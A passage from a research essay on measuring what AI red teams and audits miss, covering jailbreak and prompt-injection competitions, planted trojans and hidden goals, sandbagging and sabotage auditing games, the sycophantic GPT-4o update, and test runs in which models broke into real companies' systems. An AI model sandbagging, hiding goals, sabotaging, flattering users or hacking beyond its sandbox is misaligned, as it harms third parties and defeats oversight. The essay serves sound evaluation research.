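where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers found by each team and *m* is the number found by both. The shop would conclude that about two failures remain, when in fact 41 do.

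The estimate is wrong because the first team's findings are mostly easy to find. The second team finds 82 percent of what the first team found, but only 18 percent of what it missed. When the overlap is high, the teams may have found nearly everything, or they may share the same weaknesses, and the formula always assumes the first. Good–Turing estimation, which uses failures seen only once, allows for some failures being more common than others, but it too provides little information about failures that the usual testing almost never produces.

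Software engineers have used capture–recapture since Eick and colleagues treated each inspector's list of defects as a catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) recounts that they applied it to 13 review sessions in which nobody knew the true number of defects, so they could not check their estimates. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) cites a project called VSAT that uses the method to estimate how complete security audits by language models are.

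Poor record-keeping causes the opposite error. When biologists identify animals from genetic samples, laboratory mistakes create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again, so the population estimate is too high. Red teams could create ghosts by describing one failure in two ways. If the shop recognised only 30 of the 41 shared findings as matches, it would count 70 different failures, and the formula would give a total of 83. That is closer to the truth than 61, but only because the missed matches partly offset the error that made 61 too low.

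### Hiring a different kind of team

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods, so that what is hard for one may be easy for another. If *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the chances that the two teams miss a particular failure, both miss it with average probability

E[*t*₁*t*₂] = E[*t*₁] × E[*t*₂] + Cov(*t*₁, *t*₂).

The last term, the covariance, is positive if failures that are hard for one team to find tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two teams together are expected to miss fewer failures than they would if their misses were independent.

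Suppose the shop's second team specialises in photographs and hidden instructions. It finds each of the 50 hard failures with probability 0.9 and each of the 50 easy ones with probability 0.1. On average it finds 50 failures, the same number as the earlier second team, but 41 of them are new, which leaves 9 that neither team has found. The table shows the average results for four possible second teams. In the row for equal difficulty, each team has a 50 percent chance of finding each failure.

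| Second team | Finds | New | Missed by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same strengths as the first | 50 | 9 | 41 | 61 |
| All failures equally hard | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Opposite strengths | 50 | 41 | 9 | 278 |
| Finds a fifth of the hard failures and no easy ones | 10 | 9 | 41 | 500 |

The true total is 100 in every row, so capture–recapture is accurate only when all failures are equally hard to find. With the specialist team, the small overlap produces an estimate of 187 remaining failures when there are only 9. An organization that relied on the estimate would think few failures remained after a second team repeated the first team's work, and many remained after a specialist team found most of what was missing.

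The length of a team's report is also a poor guide to how many new failures it adds, as the last row shows. A narrow specialist that reports 10 failures adds as many new ones as a second general team that reports 50. If the shop pays per finding, it will pay the general team five times as much for the same number of new failures.

Littlewood and colleagues proved that if two different methods would do equally well when each is used twice, using each once is better. If they would not do equally well, the choice depends on how good each method is as well as how different they are. Two rounds of a strong method can beat one round of it followed by one round of a weak but very different method.

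They illustrated the theory with an experiment on railway signalling software. Students trained either to check code or to test the running program looked for 16 faults, taken from real signalling work and planted in two programs. The final analysis included 27 checkers and 36 testers. Checkers missed one fault 15 percent of the time, while testers missed it 94 percent of the time. Checkers missed another fault 81 percent of the time, and testers missed it 28 percent of the time.

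From these rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that two checkers would miss 24.4 percent of the faults, two testers 30.6 percent, and one of each 18.9 percent. The last figure is slightly lower than the 20.6 percent expected if the two methods were independent. No pairs actually worked together, so the researchers assumed that, for any given fault, one person's success would not affect the other's. Combining the methods would help much less than in the shop example, because most of the faults were not easy for one group and nearly impossible for the other.

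A language model's strengths can differ much more from those of conventional software. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared language models' code reviews with the results of Snyk's own analyser, a program that looks for flaws without running the code. Claude Opus 4.6, at a medium setting, found everything the analyser found in ten of 17 classes of flaw, including SQL injection, and none of what it found in four others, including insecure transport. Because the analyser's findings served as the reference list, the comparison cannot show how many of the models' other findings were real flaws that the analyser missed. Still, it suggests that a company may gain more from adding a different kind of tool than from running the same kind again.

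The theory also provides a standard for judging outside tests of AI systems. New findings do not show that an outside team works differently, because a second team just like the first would also find nine new failures. To explain the outside team's success, one has to know whether it had a different method, more access, more skill or more time.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

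In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models so that these would not interfere with the tests. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the comparisons are not exact because each company knew its own models better.

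Anthropic found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI writes that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched OpenAI's own research priorities, which suggests a large overlap, though it does not give a number. It also valued Anthropic's tests on subjects it had not prioritised, including whistleblowing, spirituality and bizarre behaviour. But in its summary of what it learned, OpenAI does not identify a particular failure that its own tests had missed.

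OpenAI's jailbreak test took 60 forbidden questions and varied each in about 20 ways. The Claude models resisted most of the attacks but were weakest when a harmful request was phrased as a question about the past. OpenAI's o3 resisted that phrasing better, and the attacks that succeeded against it mostly used encoded requests, less widely used languages or several tricks at once. The Claude models also failed on a few questions without any jailbreak, which OpenAI thinks may point to gaps in policy. OpenAI does not say whether Anthropic already knew about these failures.

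Another of OpenAI's tests was less suited to a new target. People had found messages that led particular OpenAI models to break their instructions, and OpenAI replayed these to the Claude models. Both Claude models did slightly better than o3. OpenAI considers this unsurprising, since the attacks were aimed at its own models, and notes that other models may have weaknesses the test does not cover. Replaying old attacks gives up much of the advantage of a second team, because recorded messages cannot adapt to Claude's replies as the original testers could have.

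A second team can also report failures that are not real. In the jailbreak test, the Claude models at first scored below o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the transcripts, OpenAI concluded that most of the difference came from mistakes by its automatic judge. The judge recognised blunt refusals but often marked a reply as a failure if the model redirected the request, and this happened more often with Claude. In one case, Opus 4 was asked how a landlord could get round anti-discrimination laws. It gave ordinary screening criteria and advised applying them equally to everyone, but the judge scored this as a successful jailbreak.

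Some apparent successes were doubtful too. The Claude models resisted certain requests in less widely used languages, apparently because they did not understand the requests. A more capable model might understand and answer them.

According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, both companies found that models that reason before answering resisted jailbreaks better than general chat models such as GPT-4.1. Their agreement makes this broad ranking more credible, but it is weak evidence about failures that both companies' tests would miss. Of the cases here, this exercise comes closest to changing the method while keeping skill similar, since both teams were experts at leading laboratories. However, OpenAI ran its tests with minimal adjustments, and neither company matched the effort or access that the other had used in testing its own models.

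### Hundreds of strangers

Public competitions bring in far more people than a company could employ. Kennedy and colleagues observed in 2025 that many professionals supported large-scale outside red teaming but few organisations had tried it. Two of the largest attempts, supported by AISI and several AI developers, took place on a platform run by Gray Swan, which also tested GPT-6 Astra.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the earlier competition, held in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to make AI agents break their rules, for a share of $171,800 in prizes. They attacked 22 models, some not yet released, in 44 scenarios, and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model eventually failed in every way the organisers had specified.

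The number of attempts alone might explain this result. Participants made an average of about 1,860 attempts on each combination of model and scenario. If each attempt had a one in 500 chance of success, and the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 98 percent of the time. A company's own testers might have done the same with as many attempts. The organisers also chose each scenario and its harmful goal, so participants could find new ways to cause a failure but not new kinds of harm.

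Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a later competition with stricter rules. In most scenarios, a participant's prompt injection had to make an agent do something harmful without its final reply revealing what had happened. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37 scenarios counted in the main results, and Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 13.

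For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked. This does not show that they kept finding new weaknesses, because the researchers removed only exact copies of an attack and counted a slightly reworded version as another success.

They also searched the successful attacks for groups with nearly identical wording that worked in at least three scenarios, and found five. One participant wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group, telling the agent that it was in a simulation. These attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Three of the other groups each came from a single participant, and nine people contributed to the remaining group.

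Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, all with a financial reason to use anything that worked, yet four of the five most general attacks each came from only one person. This comes close to showing that one person can find what hundreds of others miss. However, the attacks were grouped by similar wording, so other participants may have found the same weakness and expressed the trick differently. Counting weaknesses instead of texts might show much more overlap.

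The competition also shows why skill matters. The researchers later tried a selection of the successful attacks on every model. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time, but none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. A second team whose experience comes only from easy targets could therefore test Opus for a long time and report no failures, while a more skilled team would find attacks that work. Contributions were very uneven, and Dziemian and colleagues think a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results.

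Bringing in a new crowd does not guarantee new ideas. In the earlier competition, planting text that imitates a model's own reasoning was among the most common successful strategies. In the later one, it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies identified. Developers had had time to learn about it from the earlier results, so its continued success shows that a known weakness remained unrepaired, rather than revealing a new one.

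### Bounties and government institutes

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws. OpenAI lists its own bounty among its efforts to strengthen its safeguards. Bounty hunters differ from employees mainly in their incentives and their number. Companies commonly pay only the first person to report a flaw, which may encourage hunters to look where others have not. That would make them more like the shop's specialist team.

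Bounties could provide unusually good data on overlap, because the staff who receive reports have to decide whether each is a duplicate. If a company recorded how many valid reports described failures its own testers already knew about, it would learn how much the outsiders had added. If it received 50 valid reports and already knew about 41 of the failures, its testers had found 82 percent of what the bounty hunters found. The company couldn't conclude that its testers had found 82 percent of all failures, because the hunters may share their weaknesses. It would also need to know how many people looked and found nothing, because receiving only three reports could mean that the product is strong or that the prize was too small to be worth the trouble.

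Government institutes usually have more expertise than the average hunter and sometimes better access. AISI's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 shows that an outside team can break a model that its maker has already tested. Since OpenAI had supplied the requests, AISI found a new method of attack rather than a new kind of harm. Without a record of what OpenAI's own testers had tried, outsiders cannot tell whether AISI succeeded because of its method, its skill or the time it spent.

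The Eckhardt–Lee argument applies to the outsiders' clean result on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Their thousands of hours of testing would add more the further their methods differed from those of Anthropic's own testers. If the methods were similar, the jailbreaks left to find would have been the hard ones, and the extra hours would add less than they seem to. Published accounts of such tests would be more useful if they described how the outsiders' approach differed from the developer's.

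SecureBio's discovery that GPT-6.2 Astra relied on its classifiers is a clearer case. SecureBio needed special access to find this, but OpenAI necessarily had the same access. SecureBio therefore contributed the decision to run that test, or at least to report the result.

### The missing comparison

Published figures for the overlap between AI red teams are hard to find. The groups of attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' competition come closest, but they are based on matching texts instead of failures, and they show overlap between individual participants instead of teams. OpenAI's account of the exchange with Anthropic describes agreement but doesn't quantify it. Without a list of failures matched across teams, nobody can apply even the simple capture–recapture formula, let alone check whether its assumptions hold.

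A developer could collect the data without much extra work. Two teams would test the same version of a model, with equal time and access, and neither would see the other's findings until both had finished. One judge would assess all the transcripts, and the developer would count two findings as the same failure if a single repair fixed both. That last rule takes time to apply, but it avoids most of the double counting that differences in wording would cause.

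To learn whether a different method helps, the developer would also need a third team that works like the first. Suppose the first team finds 50 failures. If a similar team then adds nine and a team of specialists adds 30, the specialists' method probably made the difference, although the developer should repeat the comparison before relying on it. If both add nine, the developer has learned mainly that more testing finds more failures. None of the outside tests described here included this comparison, so their results are good evidence that the first testers missed some failures, but much weaker evidence that the first testers could not have found them.

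## Tests of the testers with deliberately planted flaws

The overlap between two teams' findings is a poor guide to what both missed, because nobody has a full list of a model's failures. An organiser can avoid this problem by planting known failures in the model. Suppose an engineer at the furniture shop secretly adds ten faults, including the gift-card refund, to a copy of the assistant and gives it to the testers. If they report six of the ten, the engineer knows which four they missed.

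Planting faults measures a team's misses more directly than any other kind of evidence, and the result provides the detection rate that Kaur's positive controls require. But ten faults is a small sample. If they represent a larger class of similar faults, finding six of them is compatible with a detection rate anywhere from 26 to 88 percent for that class.

For the test to be fair, the engineer has to check that each planted fault appears, since testers can't find one that the training failed to install. The testers must not know what the faults are, and they need fixed time and access so that another team or tool can take the same test. The engineer scores their reports against a description written beforehand. The testers should also get some copies with no planted fault, because otherwise a team that called every copy faulty would get a perfect score.

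### An older contest over planted triggers

Researchers began with a simple kind of planted flaw called a trojan, which makes a model produce an output the attacker chose when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced a programme on trojans in 2019. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), covers several years in which teams wrote detectors and the organisers ran them on models the teams had not seen. The most successful detectors worked backwards from a model to its trigger. Others needed less computation and looked for statistical oddities in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but they did worse as models grew. Detectors that worked on images often failed on language. Reese and colleagues regard large language models as an unsolved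 problem, partly because there are too many possible inputs to search.

A 2023 competition measured how well people could do that search. As Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) explain in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 outputs. They gave entrants all the outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and asked them to find the triggers for the other 80. They scored recall from 0 to 1 by how closely the guesses matched the wording of the real triggers. The best methods scored about 0.16. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which also discusses the contest, puts the best score at about 0.17. It reports that random sentences score 0.14, because they match short runs of words in the real triggers by chance.

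Entrants did much better at making the model produce the listed outputs than at finding the planted triggers, because other inputs also worked. Similarly, the shop's testers might win a wrongful refund by pleading for it. If the shop then taught the assistant to resist pleading, the gift-card fault would remain. The contest tested only whether entrants could find a missing trigger. Because they already knew the outputs, it did not test whether they would recognize a failure.

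### Four teams and one hidden goal

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, Marks and colleagues planted a subtler flaw. Their model had a hidden goal of exploiting the biases of reward models, whose scores guide training, by giving replies that reward models wrongly rate highly. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers built an open replica by training a model on invented documents and demonstrations of the behaviour, then training it not to admit the goal.

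*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four human teams investigated the original model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the goal. Among other techniques, the teams used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the goal by inspecting which features were active.

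Success by three of the four teams is encouraging, but with so few teams the true success rate could be anywhere from 19 to 99 percent, and the result covers only one flaw in one model. The game seems mainly to have tested whether people could recognise what they saw, since the replica has 52 habits that serve its goal and so gives an auditor plenty of signs to notice. Shenoy and colleagues trained an add-on that makes a model describe its own learned behaviour. With the add-on, the replica's answers to 100 questions revealed 16 of the 52 habits, compared with two without it, but never the goal behind them.

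### Replacing the teams with software

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore describes AI agents that can take the test repeatedly from the same starting point. An agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data found the hidden goal in 13 percent of runs, and it tended to fixate on its early ideas. When Anthropic ran many copies and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. A single run mostly missed the goal by chance, since the same agent could find it on another try.

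Anthropic also tested an agent that starts many conversations to provoke bad behaviour of any kind. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read through the many suspicious transcripts it produced. A third agent, which needed a researcher to describe the behaviour first, wrote tests that distinguished flawed models from clean ones in 88 percent of runs. These figures measure different tasks. Anthropic cautions that it developed the goal-finding agent on the same game it used to score the agent, which may have inflated the result.

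AuditBench is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in four models, for a total of 56 models. They varied whether the training material demonstrated the behaviour in chats or described it in invented documents, and how strongly they trained the model against confessing. The training against confessing mattered because models trained on documents had at first confessed in about 51 percent of replies to test questions, according to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary of the work.

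The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour. The table gives its average success rate across all 56 models.

| What the auditor had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| A helper that collects raw text continuations | 58.0% |
| A helper that has the target write users' messages | 53.2% |
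| A helper that supplies openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated red teamer | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helpers were other language models that wrote many varied prompts. When the auditor had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. It often failed to use the techniques, and in two-thirds of the runs where raw text continuation was available, the auditor never tried it.

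The auditor's success also depended on which flaw was planted. Using chat alone, it could find behaviours that appear in most replies, such as flattery. In 60 of 64 runs it also identified a model that withholds information from users who might harm animals, but it identified a model that agrees with users' mistakes only 17 times. With Petri's reports, it caught the model that agrees with mistakes in 41 runs. It caught the model that withholds information in only 37, because it relied on the reports and explored less for itself.

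One planted behaviour resembles the shop's gift-card fault. The model gives Anthropic researchers nothing but praise and treats everyone else normally, so an auditor who never claims to work there sees nothing wrong. The auditor rarely found this through chat alone. When a helper had the model write users' messages, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then made the same claim and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models trained less heavily against confessing. A tester can therefore sometimes learn from the target a trigger it hadn't thought of.

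The auditor also missed some flaws because it failed to recognise evidence it already had. One model becomes more and more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's reports described this directly, but the auditor took it for ordinary flattery. Another model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. An interpretability tool pointed towards programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. More conversations of the same kind would not have helped much in either case.

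The way the researchers planted a flaw mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor's success rate fell from 51.3 percent on the easiest group, models that had learned the flaw from documents and had the weaker training against confession, to 22.2 percent on the hardest, which had learned it from demonstrations and had the stronger training. No tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest group, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat.

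Later tools have scored higher. The add-on built by Shenoy and colleagues reached 59 percent, against 53 percent for the next-best tool in their comparison, although Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58 percent for their own best tool. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) returned to adjusting a model towards honesty, which had done so badly in AuditBench. Its version found 83 to 91 percent of the planted behaviours in the models trained from documents, the easier half, compared with 42 to 44 percent for an auditor without it. The earlier failure evidently came from how the researchers had built the tool, not from the idea itself.

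All these scores are generous. A developer given ten guesses would have to investigate up to nine false leads. Every AuditBench model also has a planted behaviour, so the scores don't measure how often the auditor would wrongly report one in a clean model.

### Models that hide what they can do

The game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* included some models with no planted flaw. One team built the others to score below their real ability on certain tests, as a model with a dangerous skill might do when testers try to measure it. A secret input restored the full ability, so the builders could prove it was there. A second team of three or four people had to say which models were underperforming and on which tests. They did not know how the builders had trained the models, but they had a small, trusted model for comparison.

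The testers examined ten models in all. In a practice game, they had 40 person-hours to examine five simple models. They caught one of the two underperforming models by reading transcripts, moderately suspected the other, and cleared the three honest ones.

In the final game, the builders tried hard to win. They made two of the five models underperform and gave some of the others harmless oddities, such as double negatives or sudden changes of language, to attract suspicion. After 160 person-hours without being allowed to train the models, the testers had classified only one of the five correctly. They suspected all three models that were not underperforming, and were confident that the only one fit for release was Cedar, which was underperforming on nearly everything. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

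Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19 percent of the time, so the first result doesn't prove that the testers did worse than guessing, though it doesn't suggest they did better. The testers also had to express high confidence to win, which probably made them sound more certain than they were.

When the testers read transcripts, they found nothing suspicious about Cedar but much that seemed suspicious about the honest models. One of these was the trusted comparison model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. The testers expected more from a model of that size and took its ordinary mistakes for deliberate ones. They also tried prompts that might bring out hidden ability, but these raised the scores of honest models too, and sometimes an irrelevant text worked as well as a serious instruction.

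Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, correctly indicated deception in Cedar on many of the tests. But they also reacted to double negatives, and the testers did not trust them enough to act on the result.

The most effective method was to train a model on one correct worked example of a test. This restored the performance of both underperforming models, Cedar and Oak. The testers caught Cedar this way, and they probably would not have caught it by reading more transcripts. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and the testers ran out of time before they could try the method on those. A later analysis found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, so they would probably have caught Oak with more time.

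Honest models sometimes improved under this training too, in one case by 10 points on a set of hard science questions. The researchers conclude that removing hidden underperformance may be easier than detecting it, and advise developers to train on examples of the test before measuring a dangerous ability. They offer no quantitative guarantee, partly because only one team did the testing.

Of the four ways a failure can stay unseen, this game best tests the case where a model behaves differently under test. But the builders fixed in advance when the models would underperform, so the game did not test whether a model could detect on its own that it was being tested. Shenoy and colleagues later applied their add-on to the two models from the final game. Something like underperformance was described in 33.0 percent of these models' replies, compared with 15.8 percent for models with unrelated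 flaws, but the replies did not describe the models' own case accurately.

### Three saboteurs and a human reader

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two models without this training. An automated red teamer produced about 2,100 transcripts from 700 starting instructions. A researcher who normally does this job then had two hours to classify the five models and got all five right.

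On its own, the software identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had found clear sabotage by the other two and nearly always mentioned it in its notes on individual transcripts. But the summary report left these cases out, and averaging the scores obscured them among many examples of less serious misbehaviour. The researcher found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. A judge can therefore assess individual conversations correctly and still miss the failure when it combines the results.

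Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy test. They had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and the sabotage spread to some coding work that had nothing to do with Anthropic. The two clean models did make the test harder, because they misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Compared with a released model, all three saboteurs would have stood out on average scores alone. The researchers left two cases for later work: subtle sabotage, and models that behave well when they notice an audit.

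### Are planted flaws too easy to find?

Most of these flaws came from brief extra training on a narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such training changes a small, fairly readable part of a model, whereas a natural flaw may be spread more widely. If so, testers would find natural flaws less often than planted ones.

Szablewski and colleagues tested this. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method. Tools that look inside a model still did much better on some versions than on others. When they mixed the quirk into a normal stage of the model's training, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise, it was often among the hardest to identify. Quirks were also hard to identify in models that had learned them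 from another model's replies. One tool identified the quirk 16.3 percent of the time in those models and 41.1 percent of the time in models that had learned it directly.

Planting a flaw can also damage a model in ways that make the flaw harder to find, so the detection rate on planted flaws is not necessarily an upper limit on the rate for natural flaws. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Some answered only "yes" or "no", so an auditor could not learn their reasons by asking. Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 by a gentler method. One of the tools that read a model's internal activity tended to improve most on the models that recovered the most general ability. They recommend checking that a planted model still converses, reasons and answers questions much as the original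 did.

A planted flaw may also show only weakly in a model's behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened the smaller AuditBench models by how clearly they showed the planted behaviour before any retraining, and kept seven for their experiments. If a model hardly shows its planted flaw, an auditor who finds nothing wrong with it may be largely right.

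The best reply to the realism objection is to test the same method on natural flaws, as Kane and colleagues did. Their method retrains a small part of a model on open examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more readily than one that does not. They started with five models with planted flaws, which misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the replies. Ten existing attacks could not distinguish these models from clean ones, but the retraining distinguished all five.

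They then turned to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which other researchers had already searched for strange behaviour on a large scale. That search had found prompts that made the model claim to have run code it never ran, but none that made it rage at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues retrained it on examples of each behaviour, adjusting 5 percent of the parameters that full retraining would adjust. The model invented code results 64 percent as much as after full retraining, and showed neither of the other behaviours. The correct answers are less certain here than with a planted flaw, since the earlier search may have missed something, but nobody had put the behaviour there for the test.

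Kane and colleagues have not tried the method in a realistic audit. The method removes the need to guess the trigger, but the auditor still has to name a suspected behaviour or something close to it.

Reese and colleagues give another reason to think that work on planted trojans applies to flaws that nobody planted. Ordinary training can produce "natural" trojans, in which a model learns a false shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. Some methods that teams developed for planted trojans also helped find these.

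### The testers know that something is there

In all these games, the testers knew they were playing. They may have searched harder than they would on an ordinary product, and they had less reason to stop at the first clean result. Their detection rates may therefore be higher than they would be at work.

Including clean models, which have nothing planted in them, partly solves the problem. Testers then cannot simply assume that a model is flawed, and the organiser can count false alarms. This matters because testers in the sandbagging game suspected honest models as readily as the others. But testers who know that some models may be flawed still do not think like people who expect to find nothing. To recreate that mindset, the furniture shop would have to slip a faulty copy into a routine exercise without warning, and tell the testers afterwards.

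### What nobody thinks to plant

Like any positive control, these tests can include only flaws that somebody has imagined, but that person need not be one of the testers. The builders of Cedar studied how testers usually look for underperformance and made a model that those methods would miss. This is a good reason to have someone other than the testers design the flaws.

Training also produces behaviour that nobody chose. One of the 16 habits that the replica of Anthropic's model admitted to was not in its training, and the model had apparently extended the pattern. In an open-ended search, Anthropic's red-teaming agent, which found seven of ten planted behaviours, also found that Claude Opus 4 tended towards what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state. These tools can therefore find behaviour that nobody planted, but such discoveries, like the imitated voice that OpenAI's testers came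 across, do not yield a detection rate.

Flaws that nobody planted complicate the scoring. In the sabotage game, one of the two supposedly clean models gave a plainly false report while acting as a monitor. The auditor was right to treat this as a warning sign, but an organiser who scored only against the list of planted flaws would have to mark the auditor down for it.

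## Failures that testing missed and behaviour that differs under test

Failures that come to light after testing has ended can expose gaps that no organiser would have thought to plant. Developers sometimes publish enough about such a failure for outsiders to work out why the tests missed it. However, they write these accounts knowing what went wrong, which probably makes the warning signs look clearer than they were.

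### A flattering update to ChatGPT

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports of the problem, including reports that the model supported users' delusions. OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

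OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the launch. Evaluations of subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm a malicious user might try to do. In an A/B test, the small number of users who were given the new version seemed to like it. In-house experts also talked to the model. Nobody had explicitly told them to look for sycophancy, and some worried more about changes in tone and style, but a few said the model "felt" slightly off.

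OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy for some time, the company's published rules for its models discouraged it, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of the tests OpenAI ran before each launch measured sycophancy.

Of the four ways to miss a failure, this is mainly the one where the judge doesn't count it. Ordinary conversation was enough to trigger the flattery, so users in the A/B tests presumably met it, but the tests recorded their approval as a success. The update's training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the A/B tests also measured. A model that has learned to win approval by agreeing with people will do well on a test that counts approval. Adding more users to the tests would not have corrected the result, and would have made OpenAI more confident in it.

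OpenAI then had to decide whether a few experts' unease should outweigh good evaluations and satisfied users. It launched the update, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call". It has since promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgment and the metrics look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

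The weight the experts deserved depends on how often they feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine, which OpenAI doesn't report. If, for example, they feel uneasy about 80 percent of bad updates and 60 percent of good ones, their unease raises the odds that an update is bad by only a third. If they feel uneasy about just 10 percent of good updates, it multiplies the odds by eight. OpenAI could estimate the real rates by recording the experts' impressions before every launch and comparing them with what happens afterwards.

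### Hacking tests that reached the real internet

Before releasing a model, developers often measure how well it can hack. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into the computers of a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic used exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company, and told Claude in the prompts that it had no internet access. Claude did have access because of a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed.

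On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations in six of them. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic adds a seventh run, from January, and groups the seven into four incidents.

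| Model | What it did | How it described its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, took user data and deleted records | A real company that was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository, then used credentials leaked by a security company that installed it | A simulated internet |
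| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | A replica of the internet, until it realised its mistake and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's data | Part of the exercise |

Other companies had the same problem. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for letting one of Meta's models onto the internet, where the model exploited a flaw in an outside service. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, in one case by guessing passwords, and stopped when it identified the systems as real. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, quotes Irregular confirming that the security issues were the same as in the other laboratories' cases. Three competing developers had therefore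 relied on one supplier's environment, so testing by all three gave no extra protection against a fault in it.

It is as if the furniture shop's testers had assumed their copy of the assistant used a dummy payment system, when its refunds were real. A threat model for the target would not cover this false assumption, because it was about the test itself. Anthropic writes that both companies could have checked every route to the internet beforehand and reviewed the logs more thoroughly. Reading a few transcripts would probably not have been enough, because someone who read 500 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 98 percent chance of missing all six bad ones.

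Isolating the test environment would have prevented these break-ins, but not a separate incident at AISI, which had deliberately allowed internet access during its own hacking tests. One agent created fake online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

### Why earlier audits gave no warning

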